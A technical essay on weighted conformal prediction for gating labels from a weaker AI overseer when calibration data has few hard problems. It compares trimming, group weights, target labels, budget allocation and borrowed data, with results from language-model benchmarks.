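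Trimming can sharply reduce the coverage of confidence intervals, even in large samples. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant’Anna and colleagues, 2026) simulates an estimator that combines weights with a model of the outcome and should be reliable if either is correct. With correct weights, a wrong outcome model and 10,000 observations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93.8% of the time without trimming. Coverage fell to 71.1% with a trimming cut-off of 0.05 and 33.8% with 0.10. Coverage for a bias-corrected version stayed between 94 and 95%.

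### From an average to a threshold

Trimming can change a conformal threshold much more than it changes an average treatment effect. If a treatment helps most people by a similar amount, the average over part of the population will be close to the average over all of it. A 90% threshold depends on the highest scores, which under a label gate tend to belong to the inputs that trimming removes. In the base case, trimming moves the threshold from the hard inputs' scores down to the easy inputs' scores.

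The assumption of equally variable outcomes also fails, because every easy score is below the untrimmed threshold, while hard scores can fall on either side of it. The optimality results of Crump et al. and Li et al. don't apply exactly.

Coverage has one advantage over an average with no upper limit, because an input can be missed at most once. Suppose the developer trims a share τ of the target from the calibration set but still lets the gate label everything. At worst, the sets miss all of the trimmed inputs. To allow for this, the developer can run the method on the rest at a level of (1 − α)/(1 − τ). At α = 10%, the level is 91.8% when τ is 2% and 94.7% when τ is 5%. When τ is 10%, it reaches 100% and every set contains every label. This correction can work when the trimmed inputs are a rare kind of problem, but not when they are half of the batch.

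### Choosing the cut-off

Crump and colleagues choose their cut-off from the characteristics and treatment status of the sample, without looking at outcomes, so that nobody can select a subpopulation for its results. A label gate must likewise be set without looking at the scores. Suppose the developer in the base case first computes the threshold for hard problems, and lets the gate label them only if that threshold falls in the lower half of its possible values. Lower thresholds give smaller sets, but selecting for them reduces coverage. When the gate labels hard problems, their coverage averages 73% instead of 82%, and coverage over the batch is 86.5% instead of 91%.

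Using only the calibration weights avoids this problem but, like the ESS, can hide missing groups. If the harsher variant's calibration set contains no hard problems, a cut-off of 10 appears to trim nothing, although it removes half of the target. The developer should therefore measure the trimmed share on target inputs. For an exact guarantee, the developer should also choose the trimming rule using inputs outside the calibration set, because a rule fitted to the calibration inputs treats them differently from new ones.

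### Weighting by difficulty group

Coarser weights are a milder alternative to trimming. In *Group-weighted conformal prediction*, Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) assume that the calibration and target distributions differ only in how common each group is. If group k makes up a share q_k of the target and has n_k calibration problems, each of those problems gets weight q_k/n_k. The threshold is self-normalised, so it leaves out the new problem's weight.

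They prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus the largest q_k/n_k among groups with calibration data, because swapping a new problem with a calibration problem from the same group changes the weighted distribution by at most q_k/n_k. In the base case, the largest q_k/n_k is 0.5/10 = 5%, so the guarantee at α = 10% is 85%. Actual coverage is 86%, as found earlier for the self-normalised threshold. A corrected version restores the full 90% guarantee by lowering α by q_k/n_k for new problems in group k, which moves the threshold to the ninth-lowest hard score.

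One small group can cause most of the loss in coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber ran a simulation with few groups and a coverage target of 80%. Coverage was about as poor when one group had a single calibration point and the others had 100 as when every group had a single point. The authors placed the small group's scores close to the threshold and consider this worst case unlikely in practice, but the hard band in the base case is similar.

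The method computes its weights from the calibration set's own counts. If checkers find more hard problems than expected, each one gets less weight, which offsets the larger number. In simulations with five groups and 100 calibration points, these weights kept coverage near or above the target, while weights from a separate sample of the same size tended to give too little coverage.

If groups missing from the calibration set make up more than α of the target, the threshold is infinite for every input, including easy ones. The developer can then trim those groups from the target and use the gate on the rest.

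### When merging groups hides a bias

A developer with very few hard problems may want to merge them with medium ones. Suppose the harder half of the batch is split evenly between medium and hard problems, and its ten calibration problems are eight medium and two hard. With separate groups, the ESS is 25, and a new hard problem puts 11% of the mass at infinity. This exceeds α = 10%, so the gate defers every hard problem. With one merged group, the ESS is 39.6, only 4.8% of the mass is at infinity, and the gate can accept hard labels.

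Suppose a threshold misses no easy problems, 10% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. The true miss rate over the batch is 12.5%. The merged weights treat the group as 80% medium and 20% hard, which gives an expected miss rate of 8%. The error is

(share of the batch in the merged group) × (hard share of the group in the target − hard share in the calibration set) × (difference in miss rates),

or 0.5 × 0.3 × 30 = 4.5 percentage points. Merging is harmless if either difference is zero. This happens when checkers reach medium and hard problems equally often, or when the two have the same distribution of scores. Otherwise the merged group gets its correct total weight of 50%, so a balance check on that group alone finds nothing wrong. A check on the original bands would show that hard problems have 10% of the weight instead of 25%.

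### Weighting on a learned summary

A learned summary merges inputs more flexibly. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a network on labelled source data to compress each input into a few numbers, estimate the likelihood ratio for those numbers, and then fit a weighted predictor. If the summary keeps everything the input reveals about the label, these weights give the same average loss over the target as weights on the full input. Inputs with the same summary get the average of their full-input weights, so differences unrelated to the label no longer reduce precision.

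The error bounds shrink in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the sample size, d is the number of dimensions and β measures the smoothness of the functions involved. With β = 2, 100 times as much data reduces the bound by about 8% in 100 dimensions and about 64% in five. In experiments on six datasets, combining the summary with weighting gave the highest average accuracy of the four variants tested.

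These results concern the accuracy of a predictor, not the coverage of a threshold. For a label gate, the summary would have to preserve the distribution of nonconformity scores. It would also have to be learned from a calibration set that is 99% easy, so it could well discard a feature that affects only hard problems. The resulting bias would be the same as when medium and hard problems are merged, but harder to spot because the groups have no names.

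### A threshold without an estimated ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating v altogether. They fit a threshold function h(x) by quantile regression, which uses a loss that charges 1 − α per unit when the score is above the threshold and α per unit when it is below. To this loss they add a penalty, with a strength λ and a scale β that the procedure also fits:

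λ × [β² × (average of h² over calibration inputs) − 2β × (average of h over target inputs)].

Minimising the bracket amounts to minimising the average of (βh − v)² under P, a squared distance as in Wang and Goel's fitting objective. This pulls h towards a multiple of v without computing v. It helps because, at the minimum of the quantile loss, a small change to h in any permitted direction g can't reduce the loss. That condition makes coverage weighted by g equal to 1 − α, and choosing g = v gives coverage over the target. With unlimited data, the penalised version also covers at least 1 − α of the target if v belongs to the family of functions the developer fits.

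Joshi and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells from 14 experiments, using each experiment in turn as the target. Coverage differed from the intended 90% by 1.56 percentage points on average, compared with 4.03 for weighted conformal prediction and 5.36 with no weighting. The prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods. With no penalty, the method can overfit and cover too little, while a very strong penalty adds noise.

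The method still needs overlap. The ratio v must exist, its mean square K² must be finite, and v must be close to the fitted family. In the base case, if the family contained only constant thresholds, the misfit term in the coverage bound would be 88 percentage points. A family with a separate threshold for each band contains v exactly, but the hard band's threshold must still be estimated from the same ten scores.

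If the calibration inputs include no hard problems, no term in the objective penalizes a higher hard threshold, and the last term rewards it. The threshold then rises to the limit set by the developer, and the gate will usually defer. A family linear in the features would instead extrapolate a hard threshold from easy problems, which is more dangerous because the result looks normal.

### The inputs that trimming gives up

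Trimming can exclude the hard problems that the developer wanted the gate for. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) raise the same objection in policy research, where estimates from a trimmed sample may not represent the people a policy would affect. Ma and colleagues quote a paraphrased song lyric about settling for the parameter one can estimate instead of the one of interest.

Crump and colleagues defend the narrower question by comparing it to a randomised experiment, which often uses unrepresentative volunteers and gives up some generality for a reliable answer. They add that a precise result for a subpopulation is useful for finding out whether a drug harms anyone. This defence is weaker for a label gate. Harm in one group is enough to show that a drug harms someone, but good coverage on easy problems is no evidence about coverage on hard ones.

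Narrowing the claim is still better than trimming only the calibration set, which invalidates the guarantee while leaving the claim looking broad. The easy labels may also be useful for training, if Hase and colleagues are right about the value of easy data. A developer who trims for that reason should describe the result as a training set of easy problems and document the trimming rule.

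## Checking a few hard problems instead of reweighting many easy ones

A developer can have people check a few dozen randomly drawn hard problems instead of trimming them. Each check is expensive, but it provides a score from a hard problem, which reweighting easy problems cannot do. Experiments with language models in 2026 suggest that a few dozen labels from the target distribution often help more than a correction computed from source data, but none of them measured the error rate of weighted conformal prediction under a shift from easy to hard problems.

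### Thresholds moved from easy problems to hard ones

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for answers reached by repeated sampling. A model writes 16 solutions to a problem, a reward model scores each one, and higher-scoring solutions get more votes on the final answer. The gate accepts the winning answer if its share of the vote exceeds a threshold. Conformal risk control sets this threshold from 200 checked problems, without likelihood ratios, so that on average the gate accepts a wrong answer on at most a share α of all problems.

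They calibrated the gate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and applied it to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then recalibrated it on 25 labelled MATH problems. The table shows the results on MATH for α = 10%, with wrong answers counted as a share of all problems.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K / MATH | Accepted and wrong, GSM8K threshold | Accepted, GSM8K threshold | Accepted and wrong, 25 MATH labels | Accepted, 25 MATH labels |
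|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% / 72% | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87% / 62% | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 91% / 59% | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% | 19% |

At α = 5%, the errors of the second and third models were 3.0 and 6.8 times the target. The first model stayed within the target because it was about as accurate on competition problems as on school ones. The difficulty people see in a problem affects a gate only if it changes the overseer's errors or its confidence. Both changed for Gemma at α = 5%, where wrong answers were 4.6 times as common on MATH and each was 1.7 times as likely to pass the threshold.

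The recalibrated gate is less impressive as a source of training data. Gemma's gate accepted answers to 19% of the problems and accepted a wrong answer on 6.1% of all problems, so about a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

With 50 or 100 target labels, the second model's error was slightly above the target error rate, at 11.6% and 11.3%. Rounding partly explains why the error was lower with 25 labels. With 25 problems, the rule allows one wrong accepted answer, which limits the expected error to 2/26, or 7.7%. With 50, it allows four, and the limit is 5/51, or 9.8%. The lower error is therefore not a reason to stop at 25 labels.

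More labels do not help an overseer that is confidently wrong. At α = 5%, Gemma's gate accepted nothing on MATH even with 200 MATH labels, because too many of its wrong answers had received all 16 votes. More labels did help Qwen3-8B on the hardest MATH problems, where the share accepted rose from 22% with 20 labels to 45% with 200.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter aim, which is to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. Its method sets a threshold for each difficulty group and falls back on a broader group when a small one has too little data. When the researchers calibrated the method on easy multiple-choice questions and tested it on hard ones, it accepted no answers.

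That result follows partly from the design. They sorted the questions by the same confidence score that the gate uses, so the hard questions all lay beyond the easy threshold. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead, the gate for Qwen3-4B accepted some hard questions and was wrong on 23.3% of them. With the original sorting, calibrating on the hard questions also led the gate to accept nothing, because the models were too inaccurate on them.

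A milder shift also made models exceed the error limit more often. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested on a set that was half hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without the shift. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty group reduced this to zero. With the independent measure of difficulty, the figures were 31% and 2%.

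Much of the benefit may come from accepting fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues adjusted a single threshold to accept as many answers as their hierarchical gate, the threshold protected the difficulty groups about as well as the gate did in most settings. But they needed the gate's acceptance rate to make this adjustment, and a developer with only a single threshold would not know it.

### Target labels compared with weights

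Afrin and Shihab directly compared using target labels with using weights, but for probabilities instead of prediction sets. They studied language models that judge answers, and fitted maps from each judge's stated probability to a better calibrated one. The maps included Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept, and temperature scaling, which fits a single number. They fitted the maps on 24 labelled items from one task, such as arithmetic or coding, and tested them on another. The full study covered 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between tasks. The table gives results for the main group of 448 transfers. A transfer counts as harmful if the map increased the mean squared error of the judge's probabilities.

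| Map | Labels used | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 source | 34% |
| Platt, weighted | 24 source | 34% |
| Platt | 16 target | 12% |
| Temperature | 24 source | 13% |
| Temperature | 16 target | 9% |

Using 16 target labels reduced harmful transfers from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, where the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. Comparing the 34% with the 9% exaggerates the value of target labels, because that comparison also switches from Platt scaling to temperature scaling.

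Weighting made no difference here because the source and target texts barely overlapped and the weights, clipped at their 95th percentile, were almost equal. In an artificial test with real overlap, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as the 0.257 obtained with the true likelihood ratio. The failure between tasks is therefore evidence about missing overlap and not against weighting in general.

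Sixteen labels can be enough to improve a map, but not to certify it. Even with 1,024 target labels, Afrin and Shihab's certificate, which rejects a map only when it is demonstrably bad, detected 13% of the bad maps.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested a shift in difficulty. A panel of language models voted on which of two answers was better, and a fitted map turned the votes into a probability. Calibrating on hard items reduced log loss (the average negative log of the probability given to the right answer) from 4.92 to 0.075 on easy items, but calibrating on easy items reduced it only from 3.49 to 0.49 on hard ones. After calibration, the right answer therefore typically received a probability of 93% in the first case and 61% in the second. Importance-weighted Platt scaling and separate maps by difficulty reduced this gap but did not eliminate it, so Li recommends drawing calibration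 items at random from the full range of difficulty.

The absolute numbers deserve caution. On one benchmark, a similar calibration step raised the panel's accuracy from 74% to 99.9% while hardly changing the order of its scores. Such a large gain would be very difficult unless nearly all the right answers had the same label.

Another experiment by Salem and colleagues is the closest test of weighting inside a conformal gate. They calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark with ten options per question, and applied the gate to ARC, a set of school science questions. The gate accepted 29% of the ARC questions without weights and 38% with them. When calibrated only on labeled ARC questions, it accepted 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. With 25 labels it accepted none, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 are too few to show with 95% confidence that the error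 rate is below 10%. Salem and colleagues give no error rate for the weighted gate, so the extra acceptances could be a gain or a mistake.

| Experiment | Conformal gate | Likelihood-ratio weights | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | yes | no | easy to hard |
| Salem and colleagues, by difficulty | yes | no | easy to hard |
| Salem and colleagues, between benchmarks | yes | yes, without error rates | hard to easier |
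| Afrin and Shihab | no | yes | between tasks |
| Li | no | yes | easy to hard |

### Where the next checks should go

In the base case, checking 40 more hard problems raises the ESS from about 40 to 190, according to the two-band formula. Having 50 hard scores instead of ten also reduces the chance that the threshold covers less than 85% of the batch from 15% to 4%. In the harsher variant, which starts with one hard problem, checking 40 more raises the ESS from 4 to about 158.

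The developer has to seek out these hard problems. Finding 40 of them through the existing checking process would take about 4,000 more checks in the base case and 40,000 in the harsher variant.

If checkers chose the original ten hard problems because they were tractable, the developer can discard them and use only the 40 new ones. This removes the selection bias and only reduces the ESS from 190 to 154.

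Costs differ between bands, so the developer also needs to know how to divide a budget. Let hard problems be a share q of the target, and let a check cost c_hard or c_easy. Let σ² be the variance within a band of whether the threshold covers a problem, which equals the band's miss rate times one minus that rate. The variance of estimated coverage is then

q²σ²_hard/n_hard + (1 − q)²σ²_easy/n_easy.

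One more hard check reduces the first term by about q²σ²_hard/n²_hard. Dividing by c_hard gives the reduction per unit of cost, and the same calculation applies to easy checks. In the best allocation the two reductions per unit of cost are equal, since otherwise moving money from one band to the other would help. Setting them equal and taking square roots gives

n_hard/n_easy = q/(1 − q) × σ_hard/σ_easy × √(c_easy/c_hard).

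The number of hard checks therefore falls only with the square root of the time each takes relative to an easy one. Suppose a hard check takes two and a half hours, as the grading in Pandit and colleagues' study did, and an easy one takes six minutes. The hard check takes 25 times as long, but if the two bands are equally variable and q is 50%, the developer should still make one hard check for every five easy ones.

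| Plan | Hard checks | Easy checks | Hours | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 | 990 | 124 | 40 |
| Same hours, best split | 41 | 215 | 124 | 138 |
| Base case plus 40 hard checks | 50 | 990 | 224 | 190 |
| Same hours, best split | 75 | 365 | 224 | 249 |

If the threshold misses 18% of hard problems and 2% of easy ones, results vary more in the hard band, so the best split of 124 hours moves to about 46 hard checks and 84 easy ones. The developer can estimate these miss rates from a small pilot, kept out of the final calibration set so that the set's own scores don't influence how many problems it contains.

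If a developer already has the 990 easy checks and the bands are equally variable, the next hour spent on hard problems reduces the variance about 390 times as much as an hour spent on easy ones. Another easy check would be the better use of time only if a hard one took more than about 9,800 times as long.

### Random draws and unfinished checks

Drawing 40 of the 50,000 hard problems with a random number generator gives each a 0.08% chance of selection. Because that chance is known and above zero, positivity holds by design and nobody has to estimate the weights. If a developer instead asked experts for 40 hard problems they can solve, the counts and the ESS would be the same, but some hard problems would have no chance of selection, and nobody could tell from the data which ones.

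Experts will fail to settle some of the problems drawn. Dropping these would reintroduce selection bias, but the developer can instead keep them in the calibration set with a score of infinity. The true score can't be higher than that, so the substitution can only raise the threshold, and the coverage guarantee still holds. With 40 random hard problems, 990 easy ones and α = 10%, seven hard scores can lie above the weighted threshold. The threshold therefore stays finite with up to seven unfinished checks, but an eighth makes it infinite for the whole batch.

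Fixing the number of checks in each band in advance also changes which conformal method applies. The standard proof of weighted conformal prediction assumes that the calibration problems are independent draws from one distribution P, and fixed counts violate that assumption. Group-weighted conformal prediction allows for fixed counts and keeps a single threshold. Alternatively, ordinary conformal prediction can be run within each band without weights.

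With 40 hard problems, a separate threshold at α = 10% is the 37th-lowest hard score, and it covers 90% of hard problems on average. A single threshold that includes the new problem's weight would be the 33rd-lowest hard score. It would cover about 80% of hard problems, and the easy ones would bring the overall average up to 90%. The separate threshold gives a stronger guarantee for hard problems but defers more of them. It also needs at least nine checked problems in the band at α = 10% and 19 at α = 5%. Gu and colleagues confirmed these minimums in their experiments.

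If the purpose is clean training data, the developer can check accepted labels directly. The developer first fixes the gate's rule, then draws a random sample of the hard labels that the gate would accept and has experts check all of them. If all 29 labels in a sample of 29 are right, the error rate among accepted hard labels is below 10% with 95% confidence. If one label is wrong, the same conclusion requires a sample of 46. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires 59 labels with no errors. The developer must choose the sample size beforehand, because extending the sample after each error until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

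### Borrowing hard problems from another source

Another team's archive may contain hard problems with reliable answers. Computing a prediction set from each source and keeping the smallest does not guarantee the target coverage. When Ying and colleagues tried this in a simulation with a 90% target, coverage fell to 85%. They propose two alternatives for sources whose inputs differ but whose labels depend on the inputs in the same way.

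The first, selective Bonferroni, works as follows.

1. Use unlabelled inputs to find the source that gives finite thresholds for the most target inputs.
2. Set those inputs aside and repeat for the rest, up to a chosen number of sources.
3. With k sources selected, compute a weighted prediction set from each at the stricter level 1 − α/k.
4. Keep only the labels that appear in every set.

A vacuous set from one source does no harm here, because intersecting with it removes nothing. In the harsher variant, the original calibration set would supply the limits for easy problems, and an archive of 200 hard problems would supply those for hard ones. The drawback is that each source has to run at 95% instead of 90%.

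The second procedure pools all the sources and computes the weights against their combined distribution. In simulations with two to ten sources and ten strongly correlated features, pooling gave finite intervals 92% of the time, with 91% coverage. Selective Bonferroni with up to three sources gave finite intervals 44% of the time, and those were 29% longer on average.

Pooling has a weaker guarantee, because a pooled dataset has a fixed number of problems from each source, while independent draws from the mixture would have a random number. Ying and colleagues subtract the total variation distance between these two kinds of dataset from the guaranteed coverage. Suppose one source supplies 1,000 easy problems and another supplies 200 hard ones. Independent draws would produce exactly that split only 3% of the time, so the distance is 97%, and subtracting it leaves no useful guarantee. The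 actual loss of coverage is at most a quarter of a percentage point, because the bound for group-weighted conformal prediction limits it to the largest weight of a single problem, which is 0.5/200.

If the sources don't overlap at all, Ying and colleagues suggest calibrating each region from its own source. For easy and hard bands, this means setting a separate threshold for each, with no need to divide α.

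The larger risk is that the archive's hard problems differ from the developer's. Published competition problems have clean answers, and the overseer may have seen them in training, so the true labels would get unusually low scores and the threshold would be too low. Checking a few random problems from the developer's own hard band can reveal a large difference, but with 40 checks, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 21 percentage points between the two score distributions.

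### Hard problems that nobody can check

A sceptic could object that developers use weaker overseers on hard problems precisely because nobody can check the answers, and that some answers may be uncheckable however much developers spend. The objection holds for problems that no one can ever check. Their chance of selection is zero, so by the impossibility result for missing overlap, the other data cannot reveal the overseer's error rate on them without further assumptions.

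Many problems take too long to check in bulk, but experts can still check a sample. At two and a half hours each, checking all 50,000 hard problems would take 125,000 hours, while checking 40 takes 100. The sample can support a guarantee for the whole hard band if the experts settle nearly every problem drawn and their answers are reliable.

Random mistakes by experts mostly lead to more deferral. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels, the share of answers that Qwen3-4B's gate accepted fell from 85% to 57%. When they flipped 10%, it fell to 8.5%. The error rate stayed within the target in both cases. An expert who makes the same mistakes as the overseer is more dangerous, because those mistakes lower the threshold. Using a stronger model as the checker carries the same risk unless someone has measured its errors on hard problems.

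When events will eventually settle a question, as with a forecast or a prediction about an experiment, a developer can use the outcome as a label, even if no expert could supply one today. The questions that resolve first may be the easier ones, so the developer should draw the sample now, record the overseer's scores, and wait for all or nearly all of the sample to resolve. The result can support a gate for later batches of the same kind if the overseer hasn't changed, but it can't justify accepting labels in the meantime.

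Deferral doesn't require labels for hard problems, but it provides no evidence of the overseer's accuracy on them. If the slower check is also impossible and a developer accepts a deferred problem's label anyway, the developer is relying on an assumption about the overseer and should record that assumption.

### An order for the decisions

The remedies depend on one another, so the order matters. A developer can go through them as follows.

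1. Divide the target inputs into bands, and record each band's share of the target and its number of checked problems.
2. Find out how the hard problems in the calibration set got there. If checkers finished only the ones they found tractable and nobody recorded what made them so, set those problems aside.
3. Check more hard problems if experts can settle nearly all of a random sample. Divide the budget with the allocation formula, then set a threshold for each band or use group weights. If the gate still defers most hard problems after 50 or 100 checks, the overseer is probably the obstacle, and further checks are unlikely to change much.
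4. Weight the existing data if more checks are impossible, the checked hard problems are a fair sample, and each band has enough of them for a finite threshold. Include the new problem's weight. In the base case, this means relying on ten hard scores.
5. Clip only if the heavily weighted inputs make up a small part of the target, so that the bias is well below α. Choose the cap before looking at the scores and subtract the bias from α. A batch that is half hard fails this test.
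6. Trim any band that still lacks support from both the calibration set and the target, and report the share of the target removed.
7. Defer every problem in the trimmed bands, however confident the overseer is. In the harsher variant without further checks, that is all 50,000 hard problems.
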